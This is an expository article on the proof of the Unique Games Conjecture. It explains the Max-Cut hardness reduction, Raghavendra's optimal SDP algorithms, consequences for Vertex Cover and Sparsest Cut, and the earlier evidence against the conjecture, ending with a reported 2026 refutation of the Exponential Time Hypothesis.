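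For each vertex v in V, the proof rearranges each neighbour's table according to its rule, then averages the tables into a single function gᵥ. Because the test chooses w and w′ independently, its chance of accepting at v is what the one-table test would give for gᵥ. If the overall chance of accepting is above 0.742 + ε, the chance at v is above 0.742 + ε/2 for at least a fraction ε/2 of the vertices v in V. For each of these vertices, Majority Is Stablest implies that some coordinate j has influence at least δ on gᵥ, and the proof gives v the label j.

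A coordinate can influence an average only if it influences many of the functions being averaged. For at least a fraction δ/2 of v's neighbours w, the partner of j has influence at least δ/2 on w's table. So we list the labels with influence at least δ/2 on w's table and assign w one of them at random. If the list is short, the chosen label has a fair chance of being the partner of j, which satisfies the edge between v and w.

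With influence as defined so far, the list could be long. If a table contains the product of all M signs, flipping any one of them changes the entry, so every label has influence 1. To avoid this, the proof writes a function as its Fourier expansion, a weighted sum of products of signs. The squares of the weights add up to at most 1, and the influence of a coordinate is the total of these squares over all products that contain it. The proof counts only products of at most k signs, so each square contributes to the influence of at most k coordinates. These "low-degree" influences therefore add up to at most k, which limits the list to at most 2k/δ labels.

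Leaving out the long products has little effect, because noise almost erases them. Noise multiplies a 20-sign product's contribution to the noise stability by 0.689²⁰, which is below 0.001. Majority Is Stablest therefore remains true with low-degree influences.

Multiplying the three fractions, the labelling satisfies on average at least

(ε/2) × (δ/2) × (δ/2k)

of the game's edges. With invented values of ε = δ = 0.01 and k = 100, the lists have at most 20,000 labels and the labelling satisfies just over one edge in a billion. That is a tiny fraction, but it does not depend on M. The Unique Games Conjecture covers games whose value in the bad case is below one in a billion, at the price of more labels, so one can start from such games. A cut above 0.742 + ε would then contradict the bound on the game's value.

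The numbers involved are far too extreme for practical use. Games of value below one in a billion need more than a billion labels, and each table then has more than 2 to the power of a billion entries. Ignoring constant factors, the error bound in *Noise stability of functions with low influences* requires influences below about 10⁻²⁵⁰ to make the error 0.01. But NP-hardness only requires that these quantities stay fixed while the game grows.

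The one-to-one rules matter when the test rearranges x. As in the two-bit test described earlier, the rearranged string is still uniformly random, so it gives no information about which v the test picked. Uniqueness also keeps the decoding simple, because label j of v has exactly one partner at w, and the influence of j on the rearranged table is the influence of that partner. Under a d-to-1 rule, the influence could come from any of d labels.

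### Why both proofs use the same angle

The numbers 0.845 and 0.742 appear both for vectors in the algorithm and for tables in the hardness proof. Khot and colleagues explain this coincidence informally with a graph that Feige and Schechtman had studied. Its vertices are all the points of a high-dimensional sphere, and its edges join points about 133.6 degrees apart.

Each point in this graph can serve as its own vector in the relaxation, so every edge contributes 0.845. Feige and Schechtman showed that any hyperplane through the centre gives the best cut, which cuts 0.742 of the edges. The true optimum is therefore only 0.878 times the relaxation's, which makes this graph a worst case for the algorithm.

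The strings of M signs are the corners of a cube in M dimensions, and after scaling they lie on the sphere. When M is large, two strings with correlation −0.689 are almost always about 133.6 degrees apart, so the graph of the one-table test is roughly Feige and Schechtman's graph restricted to the corners. A typical hyperplane still cuts about 0.742 of the edges. But a hyperplane perpendicular to one of the cube's axes is a dictator, since it separates the corners by a single sign, and it cuts 0.845 of the edges.

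Unlike a sphere, which looks the same from every direction, a cube has M special directions, one for each label. The Majority Is Stablest theorem implies that a cut can include noticeably more than a 0.742 fraction of the edges only if it depends noticeably on at least one of these directions. Replacing the whole sphere with the corners of the cube therefore turns the algorithm's worst-case graph into a way to hide a label.

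The correspondence holds at other angles too. For every ρ strictly between −1 and 0, the reduction makes it NP-hard to tell graphs with a cut containing a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of the edges from graphs whose best cut contains at most arccos(ρ)/π + ε. Whenever (1 − ρ)/2 is at least 0.845, the Goemans–Williamson algorithm guarantees a cut of arccos(ρ)/π on the first kind of graph. At 160 degrees, for example, the two fractions are 97.0 and 88.9 percent. For nearly perfect cuts they are 1 − η and about 1 − (2/π)√η, so the loss from 99 to 93.6 percent is also unavoidable. Since Max-Cut is itself a unique game with two labels, this also describes how hard unique games remain with the fewest possible labels.

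Khot and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that, by their theorem, any efficient algorithm that improved on 0.878 would refute the Unique Games Conjecture. The proof of the conjecture rules out such an algorithm unless P equals NP. There may still be better algorithms for special kinds of graph, slower algorithms with better ratios, and improvements that shrink to nothing as graphs grow. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists a separate proof of the Max-Cut limit, dated the same day as the proof of the conjecture, that starts from known results on Label Cover and does not use unique games.

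## What else does it imply, and why do semidefinite programs mark the limit?

By 2008, researchers had used the Unique Games Conjecture to find the exact limits of several other problems, and each time the limit equalled the ratio achieved by an algorithm based on semidefinite programming (SDP). *How to Round Any CSP* points out that these algorithms round their vectors in different ways but all start from roughly the same relaxation. Raghavendra (2008) explained the pattern in *Optimal Algorithms and Inapproximability Results for Every CSP?*. If the conjecture is true and P does not equal NP, one simple SDP gives the best ratio any fast algorithm can achieve for every CSP whose constraints and alphabets have bounded size.

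### One relaxation for every CSP

The SDP for Max-Cut has one vector per variable, while Raghavendra's has one for each possible value of each variable, along with a probability distribution for every constraint. For the clause "x or y or not z", the distribution has eight probabilities, one for each way to set the three variables. The SDP's objective includes the total probability of the seven ways that make the clause true. The vectors keep the distributions consistent with one another. For example, the inner product of the vectors for "x is true" and "y is false" must equal the probability of that combination in every constraint that contains both variables.

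The distributions agree on pairs of variables, but they need not come from a single distribution over complete assignments. In a triangle, for example, the relaxation makes the two ends of each edge differ with probability 3/4, but under any distribution over actual cuts, that probability averages at most 2/3 over the edges.

Raghavendra's theorem compares the relaxation's optimum with the true value at each level separately. For a number c below 1, let S(c) be the lowest true value among instances on which the relaxation's optimum is c. Assuming the conjecture, it is NP-hard to guarantee noticeably more than S(c) on instances whose true value is c. The theorem also covers minimization problems, because it allows negative scores for constraints.

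### From a gap to a dictatorship test

The proof turns any single instance with a gap between the relaxation and the truth into a dictatorship test. The five-vertex cycle is a small example for Max-Cut, since the relaxation counts 0.905 per edge and the best cut contains only 0.8 of the edges. The test for a function f on strings of M signs works as follows:

1. Pick a random edge of the cycle.
2. Draw a pair of signs from the relaxation's distribution for that edge, in which each sign is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and the two differ with probability 0.905.
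3. Repeat this draw M times independently. The first signs of the pairs form a string x and the second signs form a string y.
4. Flip each sign of both strings with a very small probability.
5. Accept if f(x) and f(y) differ.

A dictator depends on only one of the M pairs, so it passes with probability 0.905, minus a small loss from the flips in step 4. For other gap instances too, a dictator passes with probability close to the relaxation's value.

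Now suppose no coordinate has much influence on f. Raghavendra writes f as a polynomial in the signs and uses the invariance principle to replace the signs with normal variables that have the same correlations. We get these variables by drawing M random directions and projecting the relaxation's vector for each vertex i onto all of them, which gives M numbers per vertex. Putting the numbers for vertex i into the polynomial gives a value that almost always lies between −1 and 1, and this value sets the probability that vertex i goes to the first side of the cut.

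This procedure cuts the five-vertex cycle, and the average fraction of edges it cuts is almost exactly the probability that f passes the test. No cut of the cycle contains more than 0.8 of the edges, so f passes with probability at most slightly more than 0.8.

The Max-Cut proof of Khot and colleagues needed the Majority Is Stablest theorem to identify the best function without influential coordinates. Raghavendra doesn't need to know which function is best, because the true optimum of the gap instance limits all such functions. His argument therefore works even for constraints whose most stable functions nobody knows.

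The rest of the reduction follows the one for Max-Cut, with a table of values for each vertex of a unique game. It implies that graphs with a cut of about 90.5 percent are hard to distinguish from graphs whose best cut is about 80 percent, which rules out ratios above 0.884. Starting from the worst gap instance instead of the five-vertex cycle gives 0.878. The test uses only the kinds of constraints that occur in the gap instance, so a gap for any CSP, such as Max-3-SAT, gives hardness for that same CSP.

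### The rounding algorithm

The same argument provides an algorithm, as Yi Wu noticed independently. Every function f gives a way to round the vectors of the relaxation. The algorithm tries a finite list of functions that includes a close approximation to every possible one, and keeps the best solution.

To see why this is optimal, suppose the relaxation's optimum on some instance is c, and no function in the list produces a solution of value above s. In the test built from that instance, dictators pass with probability about c, and functions without influential coordinates pass with probability at most about s. Under the conjecture, it is therefore NP-hard to distinguish instances of value c from instances of value s, so no fast algorithm can guarantee more than s on instances of value c unless P equals NP.

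The algorithm runs in polynomial time because M and the length of the list don't depend on the size of the instance. But it is far from practical. With M = 10 and 11 permitted values for each entry of a function's table, the list would contain 11¹⁰²⁴ functions, more than 10¹⁰⁶⁶.

The proof shows that the algorithm's ratio equals the hardness limit, but it doesn't give the ratio's value. For CSPs with two variables per constraint, Raghavendra gives a separate procedure that computes the integrality gap to any desired precision.

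Researchers had hoped that larger semidefinite programs, with many more constraints on the vectors, would give better ratios. The theorem shows that if the conjecture is true and P does not equal NP, larger programs can't improve the ratio for any CSP. In Quanta Magazine's *First Big Steps Toward Proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018), the complexity theorist Irit Dinur described the appeal of having "one beautiful explanation for a lot of things".

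The theorem does not cover perfect completeness, the case where all the constraints can be satisfied at once. Other methods can do better than semidefinite programs there, as Gaussian elimination does for linear equations. Raghavendra also excludes problems whose constraints must all hold, such as Vertex Cover and graph colouring.

### Vertex Cover

Khot and Regev, in *Vertex Cover Might be Hard to Approximate to within 2 − ε*, had already determined the threshold for Vertex Cover, assuming the conjecture. The vertices that a cover leaves out form an independent set, meaning that no edge joins two of them. Under the same assumption, Khot and Regev proved that it is NP-hard to tell graphs with an independent set of nearly half the vertices from graphs in which every independent set is tiny. The smallest cover contains just over half of the vertices in the first case and nearly all in the second.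 If these fractions are 0.52 and 0.99, their ratio is about 1.9, and it approaches 2 as the fractions approach 1/2 and 1.

The reduction creates a vertex (v, F) for every vertex v of the unique game and every set F of labels. If v and w share a constraint, the reduction joins (v, F) to (w, G) whenever that constraint pairs no label in F with a label in G. It gives (v, F) a weight proportional to the probability of getting F when each label enters the set independently with probability p, where p is slightly below 1/2.

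Suppose first that a labelling satisfies every constraint. Take all the vertices (v, F) for which F contains the label of v. If (v, F) and (w, G) are two of these vertices, and v and w share a constraint, then F and G contain a matching pair of labels, so the reduction puts no edge between the two vertices. The chosen vertices therefore form an independent set with a fraction p of the total weight.

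A few violated constraints could ruin this set, because each one creates edges inside it. If 1 percent of the constraints fail but they touch most of the game's vertices, removing every affected vertex would leave few vertices. Khot and Regev therefore proved that the conjecture implies a stronger form of itself. In the good case of that form, the labelling satisfies every constraint among the vertices that remain after a suitable small fraction is deleted.

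The probability p has to be below 1/2 because the sets with more than half of the labels also form an independent set, whether or not a good labelling exists. With seven labels, for example, any two sets of four labels contain a matching pair, whatever the permutation, since 4 + 4 is more than 7. If p were above 1/2, most of the weight would lie on such sets. With p = 0.45 and 10,000 labels, they have less than 10⁻²⁰ of the weight.

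For the converse, Khot and Regev start from an independent set that contains a fraction δ of the weight and recover a labelling. For many vertices v, the sets F paired with v in the independent set have a total weight of at least δ/2 within v's own part of the graph. A theorem by Ehud Friedgut implies that membership in such a family depends almost entirely on a few labels, whose number doesn't grow with the alphabet. Khot and Regev put these labels, and any others with noticeable influence, on a short list for v. If the lists of two neighbours contained no matching pair, each family would contain a set such that the two sets had no matching pair either. The reduction would have joined them by an edge, which is impossible in an independent set. So the short lists contain a matching pair for every constraint between these vertices, and a game of very low value has no such lists.

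Without the conjecture, progress was slow. Dinur and Safra's *On the hardness of approximating vertex cover* raised Håstad's bound of 7/6 to 10√5 − 21, about 1.3606, and a series of papers completed in 2018 raised it to √2.

Khot and Regev's argument also covers hypergraphs, where each edge has k vertices and the cover must contain at least one of them. The simple algorithm has ratio k, and under the conjecture no fast algorithm does better. In *Improved Multilayered PCPs and Hypergraph Vertex Cover*, Karthik C.S. and Minzer (2026) prove this for k ≥ 4 without assuming the conjecture. They obtained the proof with the language model ChatGPT 5.6 Pro. For k = 3, their bound is 1 + √2, about 2.414.

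### Cuts and orderings

Min-UnCut asks for the smallest number of edges whose removal leaves a graph that can be properly coloured with two colours. These are the edges that the largest cut misses, so Max-Cut and Min-UnCut have the same exact solutions, but their approximation ratios are very different. Under the conjecture, the Max-Cut result for nearly perfect cuts makes it NP-hard to tell whether the best cut misses a fraction η of the edges or a fraction of about (2/π)√η. For η = 0.0001, these fractions are 0.01 percent and 0.64 percent, a factor of 64 apart. This factor grows without limit as η shrinks, so approximating Min-UnCut within any constant ratio is also NP-hard under the conjecture.

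In an ordering problem, the variables are items to put in a sequence. The best known example is Maximum Acyclic Subgraph, where each constraint says that one item should come before another. For any sequence, either it or its reverse satisfies at least half of the constraints. Venkatesan Guruswami, Rajsekar Manokaran and Raghavendra proved that, if the conjecture is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee a better ratio than 1/2. Raghavendra's theorem doesn't apply directly, because the number of possible positions grows with the number of items. They handled this by grouping the positions into a fixed number of blocks.

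In the Sparsest Cut problem, each edge of a network has a capacity, and pairs of vertices have demands between them. The goal is to split the vertices into two groups so that the capacity of the cut edges is as small as possible relative to the demand between the groups. In the uniform version all pairs have the same demand, and in the non-uniform version the demands can be arbitrary. Khot and Vishnoi (2013), in *The Unique Games Conjecture, Integrality Gap for Cut Problems*, proved that the conjecture rules out any constant approximation ratio for the non-uniform version, a result they first presented in 2005. Shuchi Chawla and colleagues proved it independently.

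The table compares these thresholds with what researchers could prove before 2026 assuming only that P does not equal NP. In the rows with logarithms, n is the number of vertices. Amey Bhangale and Khot proved the 2/3 figure for Maximum Acyclic Subgraph in 2019.

| Problem | Best ratio of a fast algorithm | NP-hard to do better than, before 2026 | Limit under the conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Cut | 0.878 | 16/17 ≈ 0.941 | 0.878 |
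| Max-2-SAT | 0.940 | 21/22 ≈ 0.955 | 0.940 |
| Maximum Acyclic Subgraph | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Vertex Cover | 2 | 1.36, then √2 ≈ 1.414 | 2 |
| Vertex Cover, k vertices per edge (k ≥ 3) | k | k − 1 | k |
| Min-UnCut | about √(log n) | some constant above 1 | no constant ratio |
| Sparsest Cut, non-uniform | about √(log n) | some constant above 1 | no constant ratio |

Because the conjecture has been proved, every limit in the last column follows from P ≠ NP. In the first five rows, the limit equals the ratio of a known algorithm, apart from improvements that vanish as the input grows. In the last two rows, there is still a gap between the limit and the best known algorithm. For example, an algorithm for Sparsest Cut with a ratio of log log n would be much better than any known one without contradicting the conjecture.

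### A counterexample in geometry

Some results of this research never depended on the conjecture. The most surprising one settled a question about distances between points.

Khot and Vishnoi began by constructing a unique game on which the natural semidefinite relaxation fails almost completely. The game has N labels and 2ᴺ/N vertices, and each vertex has N perpendicular unit vectors, one for each label. For every edge, the permutation pairs vectors whose inner product is at least 1 − η, so the relaxation's optimum is at least 1 − η. But every labelling satisfies at most a fraction 1/N^η of the edges. For η = 0.1 and N = 10²⁰, the relaxation's optimum is at least 0.9 and the true value is at most 0.01. The set of N vectors barely changes from one end of an edge to the other, but a labelling picks a single vector from each set, and that choice has to jump at almost every edge.

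The geometric question came from the standard relaxation for Sparsest Cut, which Michel Goemans and Nathan Linial proposed in the 1990s. A cut splits the vertices into two groups and defines a distance that is 0 within a group and 1 between the groups. Weighted sums of these cut distances give more general distances. Minimizing the ratio of capacity to demand over all such sums still finds the sparsest cut, because at least one cut in each sum has a ratio no higher than the sum's. This problem is NP-hard, so the relaxation represents the vertices by points in space and uses the squares of their distances instead. It also requires these squares to obey the triangle inequality, which means that no three points may form an obtuse angle.

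Goemans and Linial conjectured that every such set of squared distances matches some sum of cuts up to a constant factor, called the distortion. If that were true, the relaxation would give a constant ratio for Sparsest Cut. Point sets with a large distortion were very hard to find. Before Khot and Vishnoi, the largest known distortions were 1.024, which Goemans got from a 24-dimensional lattice, and 10/9, which Santosh Vempala found by computer search.

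The hardness result for Sparsest Cut implied that the Goemans–Linial conjecture was false if the Unique Games Conjecture was true and P did not equal NP. In 2005 nobody could prove either assumption, but Khot and Vishnoi disproved the Goemans–Linial conjecture without them. They applied their reduction to the game they had constructed, which has no good labelling, so the resulting Sparsest Cut instance has no good cut. The game's relaxation still has vectors that score well, and these can be combined, using the signs in the reduction's tables, into points that score well in the relaxation of Sparsest Cut.

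For n points, the distortion is at least (log log n)^(1/6 − δ), for any small positive δ. Ignoring constant factors, this bound is about 1.3 for 10¹⁰⁰ points, but it grows without limit as n increases, which disproves the Goemans–Linial conjecture.

Later work improved the bound with a different method. *A (log n)^Ω(1) integrality gap for the Sparsest Cut SDP* (Cheeger, Kleiner and Naor, 2009) used the Heisenberg group, a group of matrices with an unusual geometry, to show that the distortion can grow like a small power of log n. *The integrality gap of the Goemans-Linial SDP relaxation for Sparsest Cut* (Naor and Young, 2017) raised the bound to a constant times √(log n), which nearly matches the known upper bound. So this relaxation cannot give a much better ratio than the one in the table, whether or not P equals NP.

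Khot and Vishnoi also used their game to show that adding the triangle inequalities to the Max-Cut relaxation does not improve its 0.878 ratio. Raghavendra used the game to prove part of his theorem without assuming the conjecture. For every CSP with two variables per constraint, his algorithm achieves a ratio arbitrarily close to the integrality gap of the relaxation it rounds, so no other way of rounding that relaxation can guarantee a noticeably better ratio.

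### What does not follow

Proving the conjecture does not help decide whether P equals NP. The conjecture is that a certain gap problem is NP-hard, and this would be trivially true if P equalled NP, because a reduction could solve the original problem in polynomial time and then output a fixed yes-instance or no-instance of the gap problem. If P does equal NP, all the problems in the table have fast exact algorithms.

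The conjecture also doesn't address typical instances. Unless P equals NP, an NP-hardness result shows only that every fast algorithm fails on some inputs, and the inputs these reductions produce are enormous and highly structured. An algorithm could have the worst possible guarantee and still find nearly optimal solutions for almost all the graphs that arise in practice. In *On the optimality of semidefinite relaxations for average-case and generalized constraint satisfaction*, Barak, Kindler and Steurer (2013) proposed that the basic SDP is also the best possible method for random instances of every CSP. They had to state this as a separate hypothesis because no known argument derives it from NP-hardness.

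## Why did some experts expect it to be false?

Before 2026 nobody knew whether the conjecture was true, and some of the researchers who had studied it longest were looking for an algorithm to refute it. Arora, Barak and Steurer described it in *Subexponential Algorithms for Unique Games and Related Problems* (2010) as one of the few important open questions in complexity theory that could "go either way". They saw two main reasons for believing it. Attempts to solve unique games failed at the same points as attempts to improve on the best algorithms for Max-Cut and similar problems, and unique games resemble Label Cover, which is NP-hard, though they thought the resemblance was superficial. Algorithm designers also kept finding larger classes of unique games that they could solve.

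Assuming P ≠ NP, the conjecture would be false if a polynomial-time algorithm could solve the gap problem for just one pair of constants ε and δ, whatever the number of labels k.

### Rounding with many labels

In 2006, Moses Charikar, Konstantin Makarychev and Yury Makarychev published the strongest general algorithm. On a game with k labels and value at least 1 − ε, it satisfies a fraction 1 − O(√(ε log k)) of the constraints, where the O omits a constant factor. The Goemans–Williamson guarantee for nearly perfect cuts, 1 − (2/π)√η, has the same form with k = 2.

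As in the Khot–Vishnoi game, the relaxation has one vector per label at each vertex, and the vectors of paired labels almost coincide on most edges. In simplified form, the algorithm picks a random direction and gives each vertex the label whose vector extends furthest in that direction. Among k vectors, the furthest typically extends about 1/√(log k) beyond the second furthest. Between the two ends of an edge, the distances for paired labels differ by about √ε, so the two vertices get labels that are not paired with probability roughly √(ε log k).

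For ε = 0.0001 and k = 100, that is about 2 percent. As k grows, the leaders get closer together and this guarantee becomes trivial. A second version of the algorithm still satisfies a fraction of roughly k^(−ε/2). For ε = 0.01, this drops below 1 percent only when k exceeds about 10⁴⁰⁰. So unless P equals NP, the conjecture with ε = δ = 0.01 needs at least that many labels, rather than just the 100 required because of random labelling. But the conjecture allows any constant k, so the algorithm does not refute it.

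### Expander graphs

Other algorithms have guarantees that don't depend on k, but they work only on certain graphs. In an expander, every set of at most half the vertices sends a large fraction of its edges outside the set. In 2008 Sanjeev Arora, Khot, Alexandra Kolla and three co-authors showed that unique games on expanders are easy. Their algorithm violates at most a constant times (ε/λ) log(λ/ε) of the constraints, where λ is the spectral gap, a number between 0 and 2 that is large for good expanders. If λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.0001, the expression without the constant is about 0.17 percent. *Unique Games: A Three Act Play* cites a later result by Makarychev and Makarychev, who removed the logarithm by measuring expansion directly.

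Propagation fails on nearly satisfiable games because errors accumulate along paths. In an expander, if the vectors at the two ends of a typical edge are close, the vectors of two random vertices are close too, even if the vertices are far apart in the graph. The algorithm can therefore label one vertex, then label every other vertex by comparing its vectors with the first vertex's, without following a path.

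Kolla and Madhur Tulsiani found another proof, which uses eigenvalues instead of a semidefinite program. If every vertex of a graph has the same number of edges, dividing the adjacency matrix by that number makes each row add up to 1. The largest eigenvalue is then 1, and the spectral gap is the difference between 1 and the second-largest eigenvalue. If a graph consists of m separate pieces, 1 appears m times among its eigenvalues. A graph that almost falls into m pieces has m eigenvalues close to 1, while an expander has only one.

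### Labellings as small sets

These eigenvalues are useful because a good labelling is a piece of a larger graph, called the label-extended graph, that almost separates from the rest. This graph has a vertex for each pair of a variable and a label, and an edge joins two vertices when a constraint pairs their labels. For the four equations modulo 7 in the earlier example, it has 28 vertices. When the equations are consistent, it consists of seven separate cycles of four vertices, one for each solution.

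In the inconsistent version, going once around the square adds 1 to the label, so all 28 vertices form a single cycle. The labelling w = 0, x = 2, y = 6, z = 2 corresponds to four consecutive vertices on this cycle. The expansion of a set of vertices is the fraction of its edge ends that belong to edges leaving the set. These four vertices have eight edge ends, two of which belong to edges leaving the set, so the expansion is 1/4. This is also the fraction of constraints that the labelling violates. In general, a labelling that violates a fraction ε of the constraints gives a set that contains 1/k of the vertices and has expansion ε.

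Finding a set with low expansion is easy if its size doesn't matter. By Cheeger's inequality, a second eigenvalue of at least 1 − η leads to a set of at most half the vertices with expansion O(√η). But this set may be far too large to be a labelling. For example, if the original constraint graph has a bottleneck, the set may contain all k labels of every variable on one side, which gives no information about the right labels. When there are many labels, the set must be very small, and no known polynomial-time method reliably finds such a set.

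In 2010 Raghavendra and David Steurer made this difficulty into a conjecture of its own. The small-set expansion hypothesis is that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 for which the following two kinds of graph are NP-hard to distinguish:

- graphs in which some set with a fraction δ of the vertices has expansion at most ε
- graphs in which every set of that size has expansion at least 1 − ε

Raghavendra and Steurer proved that the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis implies the Unique Games Conjecture. They did not prove the converse, so a proof of the conjecture does not by itself settle the hypothesis.

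### The subexponential algorithm

The main theorem of Arora and colleagues did the most to encourage the doubters. Given a unique game with n vertices, k labels and value at least 1 − ε⁶, their algorithm finds a labelling that satisfies a fraction 1 − O(ε log(1/ε)) of the constraints. Apart from a polynomial factor, its running time is exponential in k·n^(O(ε)). The fraction of constraints it is guaranteed to satisfy does not depend on k.

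The algorithm cuts the constraint graph into parts that have few eigenvalues close to 1, discards the constraints between parts, and solves each part separately. Cutting repeatedly with Cheeger's inequality would discard too many constraints. Each cut might only halve a part, so getting from n vertices to √n could take (log₂ n)/2 rounds. Because the number of rounds grows with n, a large enough graph would have no constraints left if each round discarded a fixed fraction of them.

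Arora and colleagues avoid this by cutting off much smaller sets. They prove that if more than n^(100ε) eigenvalues exceed 1 − ε⁵, some set of at most n^(1−ε) vertices has expansion O(ε²). The sum of the 2t-th powers of all eigenvalues equals the sum, over all starting vertices, of the probability that a random walk is back at its start after 2t steps. Many eigenvalues close to 1 make this sum large. If every small set expanded well, walks would spread out quickly and the sum would be small. The proof also shows that the set can be found by running a walk from some vertex for O(log n) steps and taking the vertices where it is most likely to be.

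The decomposition then works as follows:

1. If the graph has more than n^(100ε) eigenvalues above 1 − ε⁵, cut off a set of at most n^(1−ε) vertices with expansion O(ε²). Repeat this on what remains until it has few such eigenvalues.
2. Treat each of the sets cut off in the same way, and continue with the sets cut off from those.
3. Stop dividing a set when it has few eigenvalues above the threshold or at most n^ε vertices. A set that small has at most n^ε eigenvalues in total.

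Each level discards a fraction O(ε²) of the edges and multiplies the exponent of the set size by 1 − ε, so about log(1/ε)/ε levels are enough for a graph of any size. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constant factors, roughly 6,900 levels each discard about a millionth of the edges, for a total of about 0.7 percent.

Within each part, the algorithm searches the label-extended graph. Each labelling corresponds to a vector of length 1 with equal positive entries on the labelling's vertices and zeros elsewhere. Any component of this vector along an eigenvector with eigenvalue below 1 − ε⁵ adds at least ε⁵ times its square to the expansion. If the expansion is only ε⁶, the squares of all such components add up to at most ε, so the vector lies close to the space spanned by the remaining eigenvectors, of which there are at most about k·n^(100ε). The algorithm tries a fine grid of points in this space, converts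 each one to a labelling and keeps the best. The number of points is exponential in the number of these eigenvectors, and this search takes up nearly all of the running time.

With ε = 0.001, it must be possible to satisfy all but a 10⁻¹⁸ fraction of the game's constraints, and the method searches a space of about k·n^0.1 dimensions. Trying all labellings would take time exponential in n. An earlier algorithm, by Arora, Russell Impagliazzo, William Matthews and Steurer, had reduced only the constant in front of n in that exponent. The new method also finds small sets with low expansion in subexponential time.

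Arora and colleagues wrote that their results did not refute the conjecture but suggested that unique games are "significantly easier than NP-hard problems such as Max 3Sat". Researchers believed that approximating Max-3-SAT to a ratio better than 7/8 takes nearly exponential time. They also expected most natural problems to be in P or to need fully exponential time, with a few exceptions such as factoring integers. Since unique games did not need fully exponential time, a polynomial-time algorithm seemed a real possibility.

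### Sum-of-squares programs

The main evidence that semidefinite programs would not provide such an algorithm was the Khot–Vishnoi game, on which the basic relaxation fails almost completely. Work from 2009 showed that much larger programs also fail on games of this kind. But *Spectral Algorithms for Unique Games* (Kolla, 2011) showed that searching the eigenvectors identifies the Khot–Vishnoi game as a no-instance in slightly more than polynomial time.

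A different family of semidefinite programs, called sum-of-squares programs, does it in polynomial time. A sum-of-squares program searches for a proof that no solution is better than some bound, using only the fact that squares are never negative. In Max-Cut on a triangle, for example, the vertices have signs x, y and z. Since x² = y² = z² = 1, the square (x + y + z)² equals 3 + 2(xy + xz + yz), so xy + xz + yz is at least −3/2. The number of edges in the cut is (3 − xy − xz − yz)/2, so it is at most 2.25, which is also the bound from the basic relaxation.

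Squaring a longer expression gives a better bound. The square (1 + xy + xz + yz)² simplifies to 4 + 4(xy + xz + yz), so the sum xy + xz + yz is at least −1 and the cut has at most 2 edges, which is the true maximum. The first proof has degree 2 and the second has degree 4. For any fixed degree, a semidefinite program can search for such proofs in polynomial time, although the exponent grows with the degree.

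Barak, Brandão, Harrow and colleagues (2012), in *Hypercontractivity, Sum-of-Squares Proofs, and their Applications*, showed that degree 8 is enough for the Khot–Vishnoi games. The proof that every labelling of these games satisfies few of the constraints depends on hypercontractivity, a property of low-degree polynomials in random signs. For a polynomial f of degree d, the average of f⁴ is at most 9ᵈ times the square of the average of f², so f rarely takes values far above its typical size. They proved that the difference between the two sides of this inequality is a sum of squares. They also gave sum-of-squares proofs of the other steps, including a version of the invariance principle, so the program can find the whole argument.

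Doubters had a concrete candidate in sum-of-squares programs of degree 4. According to *Hypercontractive inequalities via SOS, and the Frankl–Rödl graph* (2012), nothing known at the time excluded the possibility that these programs refute the conjecture, or that they approximate Vertex Cover within a factor of 1.4. The second possibility was ruled out in 2018, unless P equals NP, by a proof that approximating Vertex Cover within any factor below √2 is NP-hard. That result came from the 2-to-2 theorem. *On the recent proof of the 2-to-2 conjecture* (2018) explains that the theorem makes it NP-hard to tell unique games of value nearly 1/2 from games of value nearly 0.

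Researchers kept looking for algorithms. *Playing Unique Games on Certified Small-Set Expanders* (Bafna, Barak, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for unique games on graphs where a low-degree sum-of-squares proof shows that small sets expand well. One example is the noisy cube, whose vertices are strings of signs and whose edges join strings that differ by a little random noise. *Solving Unique Games over Globally Hypercontractive Graphs* (2023) extended the approach to graphs where some small sets expand poorly but those sets all have a simple description, including the graphs used to prove the 2-to-2 theorem. Both results covered graphs that had seemed likely to produce hard games, but neither covered all graphs.

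### How large must a reduction be?

The subexponential algorithm also restricted what a proof of the conjecture could look like, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH, which Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is the claim that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^(cn). A technique called sparsification makes it enough to consider formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to n.

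Suppose a reduction turns such a formula into a unique game with N = nᵇ vertices, whose value is at least 1 − ε⁶ if the formula is satisfiable and close to 0 if it is not. Running the subexponential algorithm on the game then solves 3-SAT in time exponential in k·N^(100ε) = k·n^(100εb). Since k is a constant, ETH would be false if 100εb were below 1. So if ETH is true, b must be at least 1/(100ε).

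| ε | Fraction of constraints violated in yes-instances (ε⁶) | Exponent of N in the search (100ε) | Smallest possible size of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | n¹⁰ |
| 0.0001 | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.01 | n¹⁰⁰ |
| 0.00001 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.001 | n¹⁰⁰⁰ |

The figures depend on the constant 100, which Arora and colleagues did not try to optimize, but the exponent has to grow without limit as ε shrinks.

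Arora and colleagues concluded that, if ETH holds, this excludes the most familiar route to a proof. That route starts with a reduction from 3-SAT to Label Cover by Dana Moshkovitz and Ran Raz. Its output is only slightly longer than the formula, with size n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to 0 as n grows. Håstad's method then replaces each label with a table of constant size, so the exponent of the combined reduction stays close to 1. Under ETH, a reduction to games with ε = 0.001 needs an exponent of at least 10.

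None of this contradicted NP-hardness. A reduction only has to run in polynomial time for each fixed ε, and n¹⁰⁰⁰ is a polynomial. Some NP-hard problems have subexponential algorithms. For example, Vertex Cover on planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, can be solved in time exponential in about √n. The standard reduction from 3-SAT squares the size of the formula, so this faster algorithm is consistent with 3-SAT taking exponential time. The doubters argued that a reduction to unique games would need a strange and rapidly growing size, and nobody knew how to build such a reduction.

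### The refutation of ETH

ETH turned out to be false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, twenty days after it released the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared the next day with an independent proof, which an internal Claude model had found on 16 October without human input. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments. Their running time is 2 to the power of

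O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The factor multiplying n in the exponent shrinks to 0, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c > 0. But the factor shrinks very slowly. Ignoring the constant, it is still about 0.13 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables.

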